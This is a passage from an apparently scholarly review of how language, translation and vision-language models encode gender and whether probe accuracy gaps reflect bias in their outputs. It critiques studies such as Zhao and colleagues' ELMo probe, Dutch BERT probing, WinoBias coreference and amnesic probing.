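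The output intercepts of 7.75 and 6.09 also have no counterpart in the vectors that Zhao and colleagues probed, because ELMo's vectors are internal states that come before the output layer. Only the part of the default inside the recurrent network could affect a probe, and for number, this was the part that went against verb frequency.

*Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2023) tested later models, measuring the gender of the pronouns that four LLaMA models predict after occupations and other words for people. After adjustment for each word's factual and stereotypical gender, "he" was 7 to 10 percentage points more probable than "she". This masculine default in the output may be absent from the models' internal vectors. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), some models that process both images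 and text answered "male" when forced to choose a gender for a florist or a nurse, even though their internal vectors leaned female. The paper found no cases of the opposite mismatch.

*Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) tests how the state of an LSTM at an occupation word affects later pronouns. De Cao and colleagues used the same model as Jumelet and colleagues, with sentences in which a pronoun refers to a person such as "the economist", whose gender the text does not specify. Changing about six of the network's 1,300 units at the occupation word switched the predicted pronoun between "he" and "she" in 96% of cases. The state at an occupation word can therefore carry gender information that the network uses later. But these sentences contained no gender cue for the network to carry forward, and De Cao and colleagues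 don't report whether switching to "she" took a larger change than switching to "he".

The single gender unit may not exist in ELMo either. Van der Wal and colleagues' model stores one vector per word and uses it both as input and to predict that word. ELMo computes its input vectors from spelling, so it stores no vector for "queen" in which training could adjust one unit without affecting other words.

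Contextual decomposition could test the default in ELMo directly. A researcher could apply it to the right-to-left network, with the pronoun as the chosen phrase, and measure how much "her" and "his" each contribute to the vector for "engineer" in otherwise identical sentences. If "her" contributed more, the accuracy gap that Zhao and colleagues found could be real but their explanation of it wrong.

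## Male and female contexts in later models

ELMo's right-to-left network has to retain "her" through every word between the pronoun and "engineer". In a transformer, the vector for "engineer" can use information from "her" directly, so a gap caused by female cues fading with distance might shrink or disappear. Later studies haven't settled whether this happens. In a Dutch BERT, whether a probe was more accurate for men or women depended on the occupation and the form of the word. In speech translation systems, probes recognised women more reliably than men, although the translations favoured men. No published study appears to have repeated Zhao and colleagues' experiment on a current language model.

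### A Dutch BERT and its occupation words

Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove came closest in *Is She Even Relevant?*. They trained a BERT model from scratch on 26 million words from Dutch books, about a thirtieth as much text as ELMo was trained on. Their probe was a linear support vector machine trained on words with lexical gender, such as *moeder* ("mother") and *koning* ("king"), instead of occupation words. They used the final-layer vectors of nearly 10,000 occurrences, with at most 200 per word. They also split the data by word.

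Accuracy on held-out words started near 50%, exceeded 68% after two passes through the training text and levelled off above 92% after about 20. Van der Wal and colleagues had found a single unit in their LSTM that carried nearly all the gender information, but the Dutch BERT had no such unit. Its best single coordinate gave 77% accuracy, and removing it left accuracy above 92%. The 92% may be slightly too high because some of the words contain others. For example, *stiefmoeder* ("stepmother") contains *moeder*, and if the model splits the longer word into pieces, the same piece can appear in both the training and test data.

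Klein and colleagues then applied the probe to occupation words in 5,148 sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"). The correct answer was the subject's gender. An occupation counted as stereotypically female if women held more than half of its jobs according to Dutch labour statistics.

Many Dutch occupation words have two forms. The unmarked form, such as *verpleger* ("nurse"), was historically male but now often serves for everyone. The marked form, *verpleegster*, refers only to women, so the researchers did not combine it with male subjects. The table shows how often the probe's answer matched the subject:

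| Subject and occupation word | Stereotypical pairing | Anti-stereotypical pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Male subject, unmarked form | 93% | 40% |
| Female subject, both forms | 78% | 46% |
| Female subject, marked form | 97% | 83% |
| Female subject, unmarked form | 60% | 9% |

In stereotypical pairings, the accuracy gap is 15 percentage points in favour of men, about the same as for ELMo. In anti-stereotypical pairings, it is 6 points in favour of women. But each column compares men and women in different jobs, since the men in the first column are plumbers and the women are nurses. The second row also includes marked forms, whose suffix indicates the gender without any help from the context. Sorting the figures by occupation and keeping only the unmarked forms gives a different picture:

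| Occupation | Correct, male subject | Correct, female subject | Answers "male", male subject | Answers "male", female subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93% | 9% | 93% | 91% |
| Stereotypically female | 40% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

The gap is now 84 points in favour of men for stereotypically male occupations and 20 points in favour of women for stereotypically female ones. This is because changing the subject from "the man" to "the woman" hardly affected how often the probe answered "male", as the last two columns show. The accuracies for men and women add up to 102% in the first row and 100% in the second, compared with 176% for Zhao and colleagues' probe. A probe that ignored the subject would average 100%.

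These gaps mostly reflect whether each occupation word leans male or female by itself, so they are not evidence that the Dutch model transfers male information better than female information. Klein and colleagues' tests also overstate the gaps' significance because they treat every sentence as a separate observation. Each occupation occurs with 26 different female subjects, and if the subject makes almost no difference, those 26 sentences amount to little more than one observation.

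The lean may not come only from stereotypes either. If Dutch writers usually call a female nurse *verpleegster*, then *verpleger* will mostly refer to men in the training text, however common female nurses are. English has no second form of "nurse" or "engineer", so the figures may not apply to English.

### What a probe for "mother" measures on "plumber"

Klein and colleagues conclude that context often fails to override what the model has learned about an occupation, but they limit this claim to the gender direction their probe found. The limit matters because their probe learned to tell "mother" from "father", where the word itself supplies the gender. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on occupation words, where the gender usually has to come from context.

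An invented example shows how a transferred probe can miss gender that is present. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, one for the gender that belongs to the word and one for the gender of the person in the sentence. "Father" is at (2, 1) and "mother" at (−2, −1). The boundary with the widest margin between them has the score $2x_1 + x_2$, so the word's own gender counts double. Now suppose that "plumber" has 1 and "nurse" has −1 in the first coordinate:

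| Sentence | Vector of the occupation word | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man is a plumber | (1, 1) | 3 | male |
| The woman is a plumber | (1, −1) | 1 | male |
| The man is a nurse | (−1, 1) | −1 | female |
| The woman is a nurse | (−1, −1) | −3 | female |

The probe's predictions depend only on the occupation, as they nearly did in Dutch. But the second coordinate identifies the subject's gender perfectly, and a probe trained on occupation words could use it to classify every sentence correctly. In both pairs, the score is also 2 points higher when the subject is a man, but this difference never changes the score's sign.

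Klein and colleagues could check for such shifts without training anything new, by comparing the scores of "the man is a plumber" and "the woman is a plumber". The comparison would also cancel the offset they left out when labelling the sentences. If the male version nearly always scored higher, the title's suggestion that BERT ignores explicit gender cues would be wrong. If the scores were the same, context might still affect the vector in some other direction. To test for that, they would have to train a second probe on occupation words in context, holding out both occupations and subjects. They could also probe the article *een* ("a") before the occupation, as Costa-jussà and colleagues did with "The".

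There is some evidence that directions learned from gendered words also capture gender in other words. An and colleagues used a direction learned from nine word pairs to predict the gender of first names. In OLMo-7B, position along this direction gave 80.6% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for the whole vector. The direction was also more accurate in Phi-3.5-mini (70.6% against 65.7%), but less accurate in Mistral-7B (67.8% against 74.0%). Mentioning that a person was a nurse moved the name towards the female end of the direction, and mentioning that they were a comedian moved it towards the male end. So context can act along a direction learned from gendered words, at least in these models. However, first names have gender associations of their own, which makes them more like "mother" than "plumber", and the context influenced them through a stereotype rather than a pronoun.

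Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, give a reason to doubt that the Dutch result is only a matter of direction. They looked for directions along which copying values from one text to another changes the pronoun a model predicts. They did this separately for the pronoun already used for a person, the stereotype of the person's occupation, and the most recent pronoun in the text. They then tested all three sets of directions on texts designed to isolate the stereotype. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for the person's own pronoun produced the expected answer in 65% of cases, those for the stereotype in 60%, and those for the most recent pronoun in only 32%.

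The person's pronoun and the stereotype thus seem to share directions. If this were also true in the Dutch BERT, a probe that responds to stereotypes should also respond to the subject, but the Dutch probe responded only to stereotypes. The comparison is loose, however, because Trinley and colleagues studied much larger English-language models that process text from left to right.

How researchers estimate the direction also matters. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) reports that, for Spanish and French inanimate nouns, short template sentences gave a cleaner direction than Wikipedia text. Subtracting the average vectors of the two genders also gave a better direction than training a support vector machine. Klein and colleagues took their direction from a support vector machine trained on sentences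 from books, then applied it to templates. They used only BERT's final layer and recommend repeating the analysis on the other layers.

Their other finding is that male information is spread over many coordinates and female information over few. This finding is based on per-class accuracies, which depend on the thresholds of the single-coordinate classifiers. The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on a threshold, but it has one value for both genders, so it cannot show an asymmetry between them. Adding neutral words like "table" would make it possible to measure separately how well each coordinate distinguishes male words from neutral ones and female words from neutral ones.

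### Translations that change with the pronoun

Machine translation offers another way to see whether a pronoun reaches an occupation word. English "librarian" becomes *bibliotecario* in Italian for a man and *bibliotecaria* for a woman. A system that follows stereotypes can often get this right without using the pronoun. To exclude such cases, Manna and colleagues introduced minimal pair accuracy in their 2025 study. They took pairs of WinoMT sentences that differ only in the pronoun and counted a pair as correct only if both translations were:

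$$\mathrm{MPA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,g_i(\text{he}) = \text{male and } g_i(\text{she}) = \text{female}\,\right].$$

Here $g_i(\text{he})$ is the gender of the Italian noun when sentence $i$ contains "he", and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A system that always chose the masculine form, or one that always followed the stereotype, would be right for half of the sentences and have a minimal pair accuracy of zero.

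The 2025 study tested three systems that have a separate encoder for the English text: OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, added three decoder-only models, which process the English sentence and their own translation as one text from left to right. These are Llama 2, a version trained further on translation data (TowerBase), and a version of TowerBase tuned to follow translation instructions (TowerInstruct). The table sorts their results by occupation:

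| System | Male occupations, men | Male occupations, women | Female occupations, men | Female occupations, women | Minimal pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 77.3% | 9.2% | 59.1% | 34.1% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 87.4% | 24.2% | 70.4% | 62.5% | 30.2% |
| mBART | 92.2% | 35.9% | 71.9% | 61.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 | 90.2% | 9.9% | 70.2% | 39.5% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 88.5% | 8.4% | 64.7% | 41.9% | 12.3% |
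| TowerInstruct | 86.5% | 40.9% | 58.4% | 65.4% | 36.7% |

For stereotypically male occupations, every system is more accurate for men, by 46 to 80 points. For stereotypically female occupations, the gap reversed with the Dutch probe, but here it reverses only for TowerInstruct. The other five systems still translate men more accurately than women, which suggests a masculine default in addition to the stereotypes.

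Most of the correct pairs in the three older systems involve stereotypically female occupations. Manna and colleagues infer that "he" overrides a female stereotype more easily than "she" overrides a male one. But a correct pair shows only that the two translations differ, not which pronoun made the difference. For "librarian", it would be "he" if the system translates the word as *bibliotecaria* by default, but "she" if the default is *bibliotecario*.

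The 2026 study provides part of the missing comparison. Manna and colleagues replaced the pronouns with "they" and counted the genders the models chose. Among translations where the software could identify a gender, 85.3% of Llama 2's were masculine, compared with 85.6% of TowerBase's and 75.2% of TowerInstruct's. Because the models default to the masculine so often, "she" will usually be the pronoun that changes the translation. Librarians could still be an exception, since the percentages combine all occupations.

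Zhao and colleagues' probe got both versions right in 47 to 50 of its 62 pairs, or 76% to 81%. This is about twice the minimal pair accuracy of the best translation system, but it does not show that ELMo's vectors contain more gender information. The researchers trained their probe only to find gender, whereas a translation system chooses a gender as part of a larger task and may not use all the gender information in its vectors. WinoMT sentences also mention two people, so a system can fail by linking the pronoun to the wrong one. The translation scores also include errors by the software that analyses the translations. It found no gender in 9% to 13% of the decoder-only models' translations, and the accuracies count these as wrong.

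### Stronger attention to "she"

Both studies also measured attention, which in the 2026 study was the weight that a decoder-only model gives to the English pronoun while generating the Italian occupation word. Manna and colleagues found that female pronouns generally received more attention than male ones. The tenth attention head in layer 15 gave female pronouns an average weight of 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. When the models generated the word for the other person in the sentence, the weight was at most 0.04, so this attention depended on whom the pronoun referred to.

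Manna and colleagues suggest that a model with a masculine default has to draw on "she" more actively than on "he", which fits the earlier argument that female cues should have the larger effect. However, the comparison has the same weakness as in 2025, because it uses only correctly translated pairs, and about three quarters of those in Llama 2 and TowerBase involve stereotypically female occupations. TowerInstruct's correct pairs are almost evenly split, so figures for "he" in that model would allow a fairer comparison.

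Even a fair comparison of attention would not measure how much gender information reaches a word. The output of an attention head is a weighted sum

$$\sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the attention to word $j$ and $v_j$ is a vector computed from that word. If the vector for "he" were three times as long as the one for "she", an attention weight of 0.10 on "he" would contribute more than a weight of 0.19 on "she".

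The results for the three models also show that attention to the pronoun and use of it do not always increase together. The attention weight in this head was 50% higher in TowerBase than in Llama 2, but minimal pair accuracy was slightly lower. TowerInstruct had almost the same weight as TowerBase but three times the minimal pair accuracy.

The 2026 figures also concern a different word from the one Zhao and colleagues probed. In "the analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", the pronoun comes after "librarian", so a decoder-only model can use it only later, when it generates the Italian word. The encoders in the 2025 study process the whole English sentence at once, so their attention from "librarian" to "she" is closer to the original question.

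### Probes that recognise women more reliably

Most probing studies of recent models report one score for both genders, which could hide higher accuracy for either one. *It's How You Ask* (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B to predict whether the name signed at the end of a message was male or female, and accuracy peaked at 71.7%. *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (2024) probed the speech recognition model Whisper for the speaker's gender and reported an average over the two classes.

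*Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It studied systems that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. In French, "I was born" becomes *je suis né* if the speaker is a man and *je suis née* if she is a woman, and in the test recordings only the voice indicates which form is right. The gender labels came from the speakers' self-declared pronouns.

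Their probe computes a weighted average of all the vectors for a recording, with weights that it learns, and then applies a linear classifier. They trained it on about 5,000 recordings, half of them by women. One system was a traditional encoder-decoder, which learned to translate speech directly. The other two, ZeroSwot and SeamlessM4T, join a speech encoder to a text translation model by means of an adapter, a module that converts the speech vectors into a form the translation model can use. The results for French, with the probes trained on the vectors that the translation part receives, were:

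| System | Probe correct, women | Probe correct, men | Translation correct, women | Translation correct, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 99.7% | 89.4% | 77.7% | 91.3% |
| ZeroSwot | 90.1% | 37.8% | 54.4% | 70.1% |
| SeamlessM4T | 86.2% | 29.6% | 17.6% | 88.8% |

The probes were more accurate for women in every case, including the other two languages and the vectors before the adapters, while the translations were always more accurate for men. If a probe's accuracy gap showed which gender a system represents better, these systems would represent women better but translate them less accurately.

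Fucci and colleagues instead attribute the strong preference for "woman" in the two weakest probes to the difficulty of finding any gender information after the adapters. The accuracies support this. For SeamlessM4T, the accuracies on male and female contexts add up to only 116%, close to the 100% that a probe ignoring its input would get.

The encoder-decoder's vectors contain much more information, and the probe on them made one mistake on 304 recordings of women and 31 on 291 recordings of men. A shifted threshold could explain this gap. If the scores for men and women follow equally wide bell curves, a threshold at the midpoint would make the probe about 98% accurate for both. The training recordings were balanced by gender, which rules out the most obvious reason for the probe to predict one gender more often. They came from 534 women and 883 men, so the probe was trained on fewer female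 voices, but that should have made unfamiliar women harder to recognise.

The choice of probe also affected the scores. On a separate test set, using ZeroSwot's vectors from before the adapter, the probe with learned weighting reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 89.6, averaged over the two genders. A simpler probe that kept only the largest value of each coordinate reached 54.5 on the same vectors.

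In the encoder-decoder, the probe and the translation often disagreed about the same recording. For French, the probe correctly identified a woman in 33 cases where the translation was masculine, and a man in only four where the translation was feminine. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) found a larger difference in the output of another type of speech translation system, which produced the correct gender for 39% to 50% of feminine words and 73% to 77% of masculine ones. Output accuracy alone cannot show whether the vectors lacked information about gender or the system failed to use it.

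Across the three systems and three languages, the probes' overall scores predicted overall translation accuracy almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$). But the nine points come from only three systems, so the correlation mainly reflects the large differences between them. It also combines the results for men and women, which point in opposite directions.

Speaker gender differs from the property that Zhao and colleagues studied. A voice is present throughout a recording, so a system does not have to carry the cue from one word to another. Fucci and colleagues' results therefore leave open whether gender information from "he" and "she" spreads equally well to other words in text. They do show that a probe can be more accurate for one gender while the system's output is biased toward the other, even with balanced training data.

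### The missing replication

A direct replication would take occupation words from ordinary text, add gender-swapped copies, train a classifier on the words' vectors and report its accuracy for each gender. Each later study lacks at least one of these steps. Klein and colleagues reported accuracy for both genders but trained their probe on other words. An and colleagues probed first names, and Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used the gender of the person described in a whole biography. Manna and colleagues tested translations and attention.

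Replicating the experiment on today's language models is harder than running it on ELMo, because most of these models process text only from left to right. Researchers would have to select sentences in which the gender cue comes before the occupation word.

The texts that Trinley and colleagues used would suit a probe test for the accuracy gap in recent models. In one text, a technician "thought that he had been having a bad day", and a later sentence mentions the technician again. Because the pronoun comes first, the vector for the second "technician" can include information about it. Other versions use "she" or singular "they", and some insert up to five sentences about another person, so a researcher could also measure how the gap changes with distance from the pronoun. Trinley and colleagues cite earlier tests in which models continued such texts most accurately with "he", less accurately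 with "she", and less accurately still with "they" and "xe". Recent models therefore show a gap in their output, but nobody seems to have tested whether a probe on the second "technician" would find one in the vectors.

The first "technician" would be a control for any bias the probe has toward one label. It comes before the pronoun, so its vector is the same in the male and female versions of a text. If a researcher trained a probe on these vectors and it labelled most of them "male", the probe would be much more accurate on male contexts than on female ones, even though the vectors contain no gender information from the pronoun.

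## Whether models act on the gender a classifier can find

Even if that test showed that a probe on the second "technician" was more accurate for men, the model might not use the gender information in the vector, or it might use it and treat men and women equally well. Three claims need separate evidence: that a probe can decode gender from a model's vectors, that the model's output depends on this information, and that this dependence makes the output worse for one group. The accuracies of 95.1% and 80.6% concern only the first. Zhao and colleagues tested for bias in outputs in the second half of their paper, using a coreference system built on ELMo.

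### A coordinate with a weight of zero

In a hypothetical model, one coordinate of the vector for "engineer" is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, but every later step multiplies this coordinate by zero. A probe can identify the gender every time, yet changing the coordinate from +1 to −1 has no effect on the output. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information of this kind, which remains in a vector after earlier processing although no later computation uses it. Training puts little pressure on the model to erase this information if it does no harm.

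A probe can also miss gender information that the model uses. If the coordinate that encodes gender is +0.01 or −0.01 while the others vary by 1, an RBF probe will hardly respond to it. But if the next layer multiplies that coordinate by 1,000, it can dominate the output.

A model can also treat men and women unequally by failing to use gender information. A translation system that ignored "she" and always wrote "der Arzt" for "the doctor" would get the gender right for every male doctor and wrong for every female doctor, even if its vectors encoded both genders perfectly. Later layers also have their own offsets, so an accuracy gap caused by the probe's threshold does not necessarily appear in the model's output.

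### Stereotypes in a coreference system

Zhao and colleagues tested coreference on WinoBias, whose sentences come in pairs. In "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake", the pronoun refers to the secretary, and it still does if "he" replaces "she", since the person who made the mistake is the one who needs correcting. The version with "she" is stereotypical because most secretaries are women, and the version with "he" is anti-stereotypical. A system that relied on meaning alone would do equally well on both types, so the difference between its scores measures how much it relies on stereotypes.

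They trained their systems on OntoNotes. One used GloVe vectors, and a newer one used both GloVe and ELMo. The table gives F1 scores for sentences like the example, in which only the meaning identifies the right person:

| System | OntoNotes | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 67.7 | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 |
| GloVe, gender-swapped training data added | 65.8 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 |
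| GloVe and ELMo | 72.7 | 79.1 | 49.5 | 29.6 |
| GloVe and ELMo, gender-swapped training data added | 71.0 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 1.0 |
| GloVe and ELMo, one kind of vector averaged | 71.0 | 72.6 | 57.8 | 14.3 |
| GloVe and ELMo, both kinds averaged | 71.1 | 71.7 | 60.6 | 11.1 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that ELMo passes its bias on to the coreference system, but most of the system's large gap is there without ELMo. The gap is 29.6 points with ELMo, which is 3 points, or 11%, larger than that of a similar GloVe system. Their introduction describes the disparity as "nearly 30% higher" than the GloVe system's, which seems to confuse the size of the gap with the increase. Even the 3-point increase may not be due to ELMo, because the GloVe system also has an older design.

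The comparison reverses on the other half of WinoBias, where grammar determines the answer. In a sentence such as "the developer called the secretary and told her to wait", "her" cannot refer to the developer, because that would require "herself". On sentences of this type, the gap was 13.5 points with GloVe and 7.1 with ELMo. Because ELMo captures grammar better, the system may have relied less on stereotypes.

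### Less bias with the same ELMo

Adding gender-swapped copies to the training data reduced the gap from 29.6 points to 1.0, which was no longer statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues retrained only the coreference system, so ELMo still encoded gender as before. Any inequality in its vectors is therefore not enough to produce the bias on WinoBias. It isn't necessary either, since the system without ELMo had a gap nearly as large.

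Retraining may not account for all of the improvement, because the method also replaces the GloVe vectors with debiased ones, and the results table does not separate the two changes. The system could also have learned to weight ELMo's layers differently. But replacing the vectors and reweighting the layers only change how the system obtains or uses its input, and leave ELMo itself unchanged.

The gap was small because the score on stereotypical sentences fell by 13.2 points while the score on anti-stereotypical ones rose by 15.4. The original system had apparently gotten many of its answers right by following the stereotype.

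Zhao and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias without retraining. For each test sentence, they computed vectors for the original and for a gender-swapped copy, then gave the system the average. This left a gap of 14.3 points when they averaged one of the two kinds of vector and 11.1 when they averaged both. (The two scores behind the 14.3 actually differ by 14.8. If the 72.6 is a misprint for 72.1, it would explain both the gap and the mean score of 64.9 that they report.)

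The remaining gap is surprising because the two versions of a WinoBias sentence are gender-swapped copies of each other, so they have the same average. A system that received only these averages would give both versions the same answer, leaving no gap. If the swapping worked as described, the system must have received the pronoun's gender from another input, probably the letters of the words, which coreference systems of this type also process. At least 11 points of the gap would then have arisen without any gender difference in the ELMo vectors.

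The probe's gap is between male and female contexts, while the WinoBias gap is between sentences that match occupational stereotypes and sentences that go against them. Both sets of WinoBias sentences contain "he" and "she". A system that was right for 90% of the sentences with "he" and 70% of those with "she", whatever the occupation, would be 20 points better for men but have a WinoBias gap of zero. A system that followed stereotypes equally for both pronouns would have a large WinoBias gap but be equally accurate for men and women. Zhao and colleagues don't give separate scores for "he" and "she", so their coreference results cannot show whether the probe's gap carries over to this task.

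### When easier extraction goes with more bias

The best evidence that encoded gender matters for outputs comes from Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They trained versions of the language model RoBERTa for coreference, each on differently treated data. For each version, they measured the gap on WinoBias and used Voita and Titov's method to measure how compactly a probe could encode gender. Higher compression means gender is easier to extract.

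They then froze the language model and retrained only the final classification layer on the original data. This gives every version the same final training, so any remaining differences in bias should come from the vectors:

| Training data | Compression of gender | WinoBias gap | Gap after retraining the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Names removed | 2.07 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
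| Gender-swapped copies added | 1.50 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Both changes | 1.54 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Compression accounted for 82% of the variance in the WinoBias gap before the final layer was retrained and 71% afterwards. This correlation mainly reflects the difference between versions trained with gender-swapped copies and versions trained without them. The last column is stronger evidence, because the vectors from gender-swapped training still produced about half as much bias when the final layers were trained on the same data.

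However, Orgad and colleagues probed for stereotypical gender. They hid the pronouns in WinoBias sentences and trained the probe to predict whether an occupation was stereotypically male or female. Unsurprisingly, models whose vectors encoded the stereotypes more clearly gave more stereotyped answers. We can learn little from this result about referent gender, which a coreference system needs.

They found a much weaker relationship when RoBERTa had to predict a person's occupation from a biography. Their main measure of bias was whether the model was better at recognising women in occupations with many women, and men in occupations with many men. Compression accounted for only 5% of the variance in this measure, but 30% after they retrained the final layer.

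The increase came largely from one method, which discarded biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women. This lowered the bias measure from 0.76 to 0.32, but it returned to 0.70 when Orgad and colleagues retrained the final layer on the original data, because the gender information was still available and the new layer used it. Bias also fell when they left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a classifier on balanced data. As with ELMo, the same vectors can support more or less biased answers, depending on the layer that uses them. Another method, which repeated biographies of the rarer gender, made gender easier to extract while slightly reducing several measures of bias.

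Van der Wal and colleagues found that changing the bias in an LSTM's input vectors also changed bias downstream, where the vectors' stronger female lean was much less apparent.

### Names that did not change the letters

A more recent study, *It's How You Ask*, seems to show a model encoding gender without using it. The study asked language models to write emails, job applications and resignation letters, ending each request with "Sign off as" and one of the ten most common male or female names in the 1990 US census. Its probe identified the name's gender with 71.7% accuracy, but gender had no significant effect on any of the six measures of length and complexity, such as word count and readability, in any of the three document types.

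The wording of the request did have an effect. The researchers rewrote each request in two styles, one with features more common in women's writing, such as "maybe" and "isn't it?", and one without them. Job applications averaged about 34 on a 100-point readability scale with the first style and 31 with the second. Changing the gender of the name moved the average by less than one point. A probe identified the style with 98.8% accuracy.

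The study concludes that the network encodes the gender of names but that this does not influence what it writes. This goes beyond the evidence, because the probe examined Llama-3.2-3B, whereas the results for the letters seem to come from GPT-4. Llama might use the gender of a name in its letters, and GPT-4 might encode gender more or less clearly than Llama does.

The probe's result is also modest. The probe used an average of the vectors for all the words in the request, including the name. With only twenty names, many would have occurred in both the training and test data, so the probe could have learned some of them individually. The model must also use the name, at least to sign the email. The study shows only that the name's gender did not noticeably affect length or complexity, which is reasonable for an email about a meeting.

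### Florists who become "male"

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, the models' internal signal differs from their answers. The researchers generated 60 images for each of 15 occupations, showing people at work whose gender was not visible, for example because they were facing away. Women hold less than 30% of US jobs in five of the occupations, over 70% in seven, and between 30% and 70% in the other three.

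A vision-language model splits an image into patches and computes a vector for each patch. The researchers converted these vectors into the space of the model's word vectors and found the $k = 20$ nearest words from a list of male and female terms such as "father" and "wife". The score of patch $t$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$\mathrm{LALS}(t, \ell) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. With 14 female and 6 male neighbours, the score is 0.4. The score for an image is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest lean in either direction.

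To check this measure, they trained an ordinary probe on 200 images of people whose gender was visible, and it was up to 97% accurate on such images. On the ambiguous images, its estimates had a correlation of 0.52 with LALS. The two measures tend to rise and fall together, but they share only about a quarter of their variation and would often rank individual images differently.

When asked what the person was doing, three of the four models almost never mentioned a gender. The researchers then asked them to guess "male" or "female". The table shows how often they answered "female" for six of the occupations:

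| Occupation | Women in US jobs | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 | Internal lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | male |
| Florist | 66% | 15% | 17% | 12% | 18% | female |
| Nurse | 87% | 67% | 65% | 42% | 53% | female |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 12% | 12% | 3% | 8% | female |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 60% | 53% | 27% | 47% | female |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 88% | 80% | 60% | 88% | female |

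Across the four models together, "male" was the majority answer for every occupation except nurses and makeup artists, or 13 of the 15. Florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers leaned female in the models' internal representations, but the majority answer for each was still "male", though two of the models mostly answered "female" for preschool teachers.

The internal lean also changed from layer to layer. For occupations such as firefighter, it was male from the beginning and usually grew stronger. For nurses and makeup artists, it was most strongly female about three quarters of the way through the network and then weakened. For florists and similar occupations, a moderate female lean in the middle layers mostly disappeared by the end and sometimes became male. The researchers describe this as a filter that suppresses female signals before the model answers.

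A shifted threshold could produce the same answers without any such filter. If a model answers "female" only when the female lean is strong, it will do so for many nurses but few florists. The model would then be using the internal signal while still defaulting to masculine answers. The disappearance of the female lean in the last layers may also have little effect on the answer. The model computes its answer at a later position in the text, which can take in information from the image patches in the middle layers, before the lean disappears.

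To test whether the gender lean in the model's representations affects its answers, the researchers subtracted a gender direction from the patch vectors in a middle layer of Qwen2-VL. The share of "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers. Each occupation had only 20 images, so the drop for nurses is seven images. The share for firefighters started at 0%, so it could not fall, and it did not rise.

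The researchers also added a female direction for three occupations whose internal representations leaned female but whose majority answer was "male". In the middle layers of Qwen2-VL, this raised the average share of "female" answers from about 22% to 100%, while a random direction of the same length had almost no effect. Gender information in the middle layers can therefore influence the answer. Adding the female direction in the late layers did not change the answers, possibly because the model has already taken what it needs from the image by then. But vectors in late layers are longer, so the added direction changed them relatively less, which could also explain the result.

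### Removing a property

Subtracting a direction and observing the output is a simple form of amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed for language models in *Amnesic Probing*. They use the procedure from *Null It Out* to remove the directions that let linear classifiers predict a property, then run the rest of the model on the altered vectors. If the model performs its task worse than before, it may have been using the property.

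Removing any directions from a vector can reduce performance, so Elazar and colleagues also remove the same number of random directions for comparison. As a second check, they give the model the removed property as an extra input and retrain its output layer. If performance recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

In BERT's final layer, a probe could identify a word's part of speech with 92% accuracy and the beginning of a phrase with 85%. Removing part-of-speech information reduced the accuracy of BERT's word predictions from 94% to 62%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 90%. Removing information about phrase beginnings did not reduce it. The task was easy because the input included the words to be predicted. When those words were hidden, removing information about phrase beginnings lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. A probe can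 therefore detect a property that hardly matters to the computation that follows.

Barez and colleagues point out that if performance is unchanged after a property is removed, this does not prove that the model doesn't use the property, because the model may have a second copy elsewhere. For example, after a researcher removes gender from the vector for "engineer", the word "her" remains in the sentence, and later layers may use it directly. A drop in performance can also be misleading if the removed directions also carry other information. When Limisiewicz and Mareček removed stereotypes from BERT, it also became worse at predicting correct female pronouns.

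### Replacing one component

Causal mediation analysis changes a vector or another part of a model to the value it would have had for a different input. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, illustrate it with GPT-2 and the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio $y$ of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change,

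$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1 \approx 93.$$

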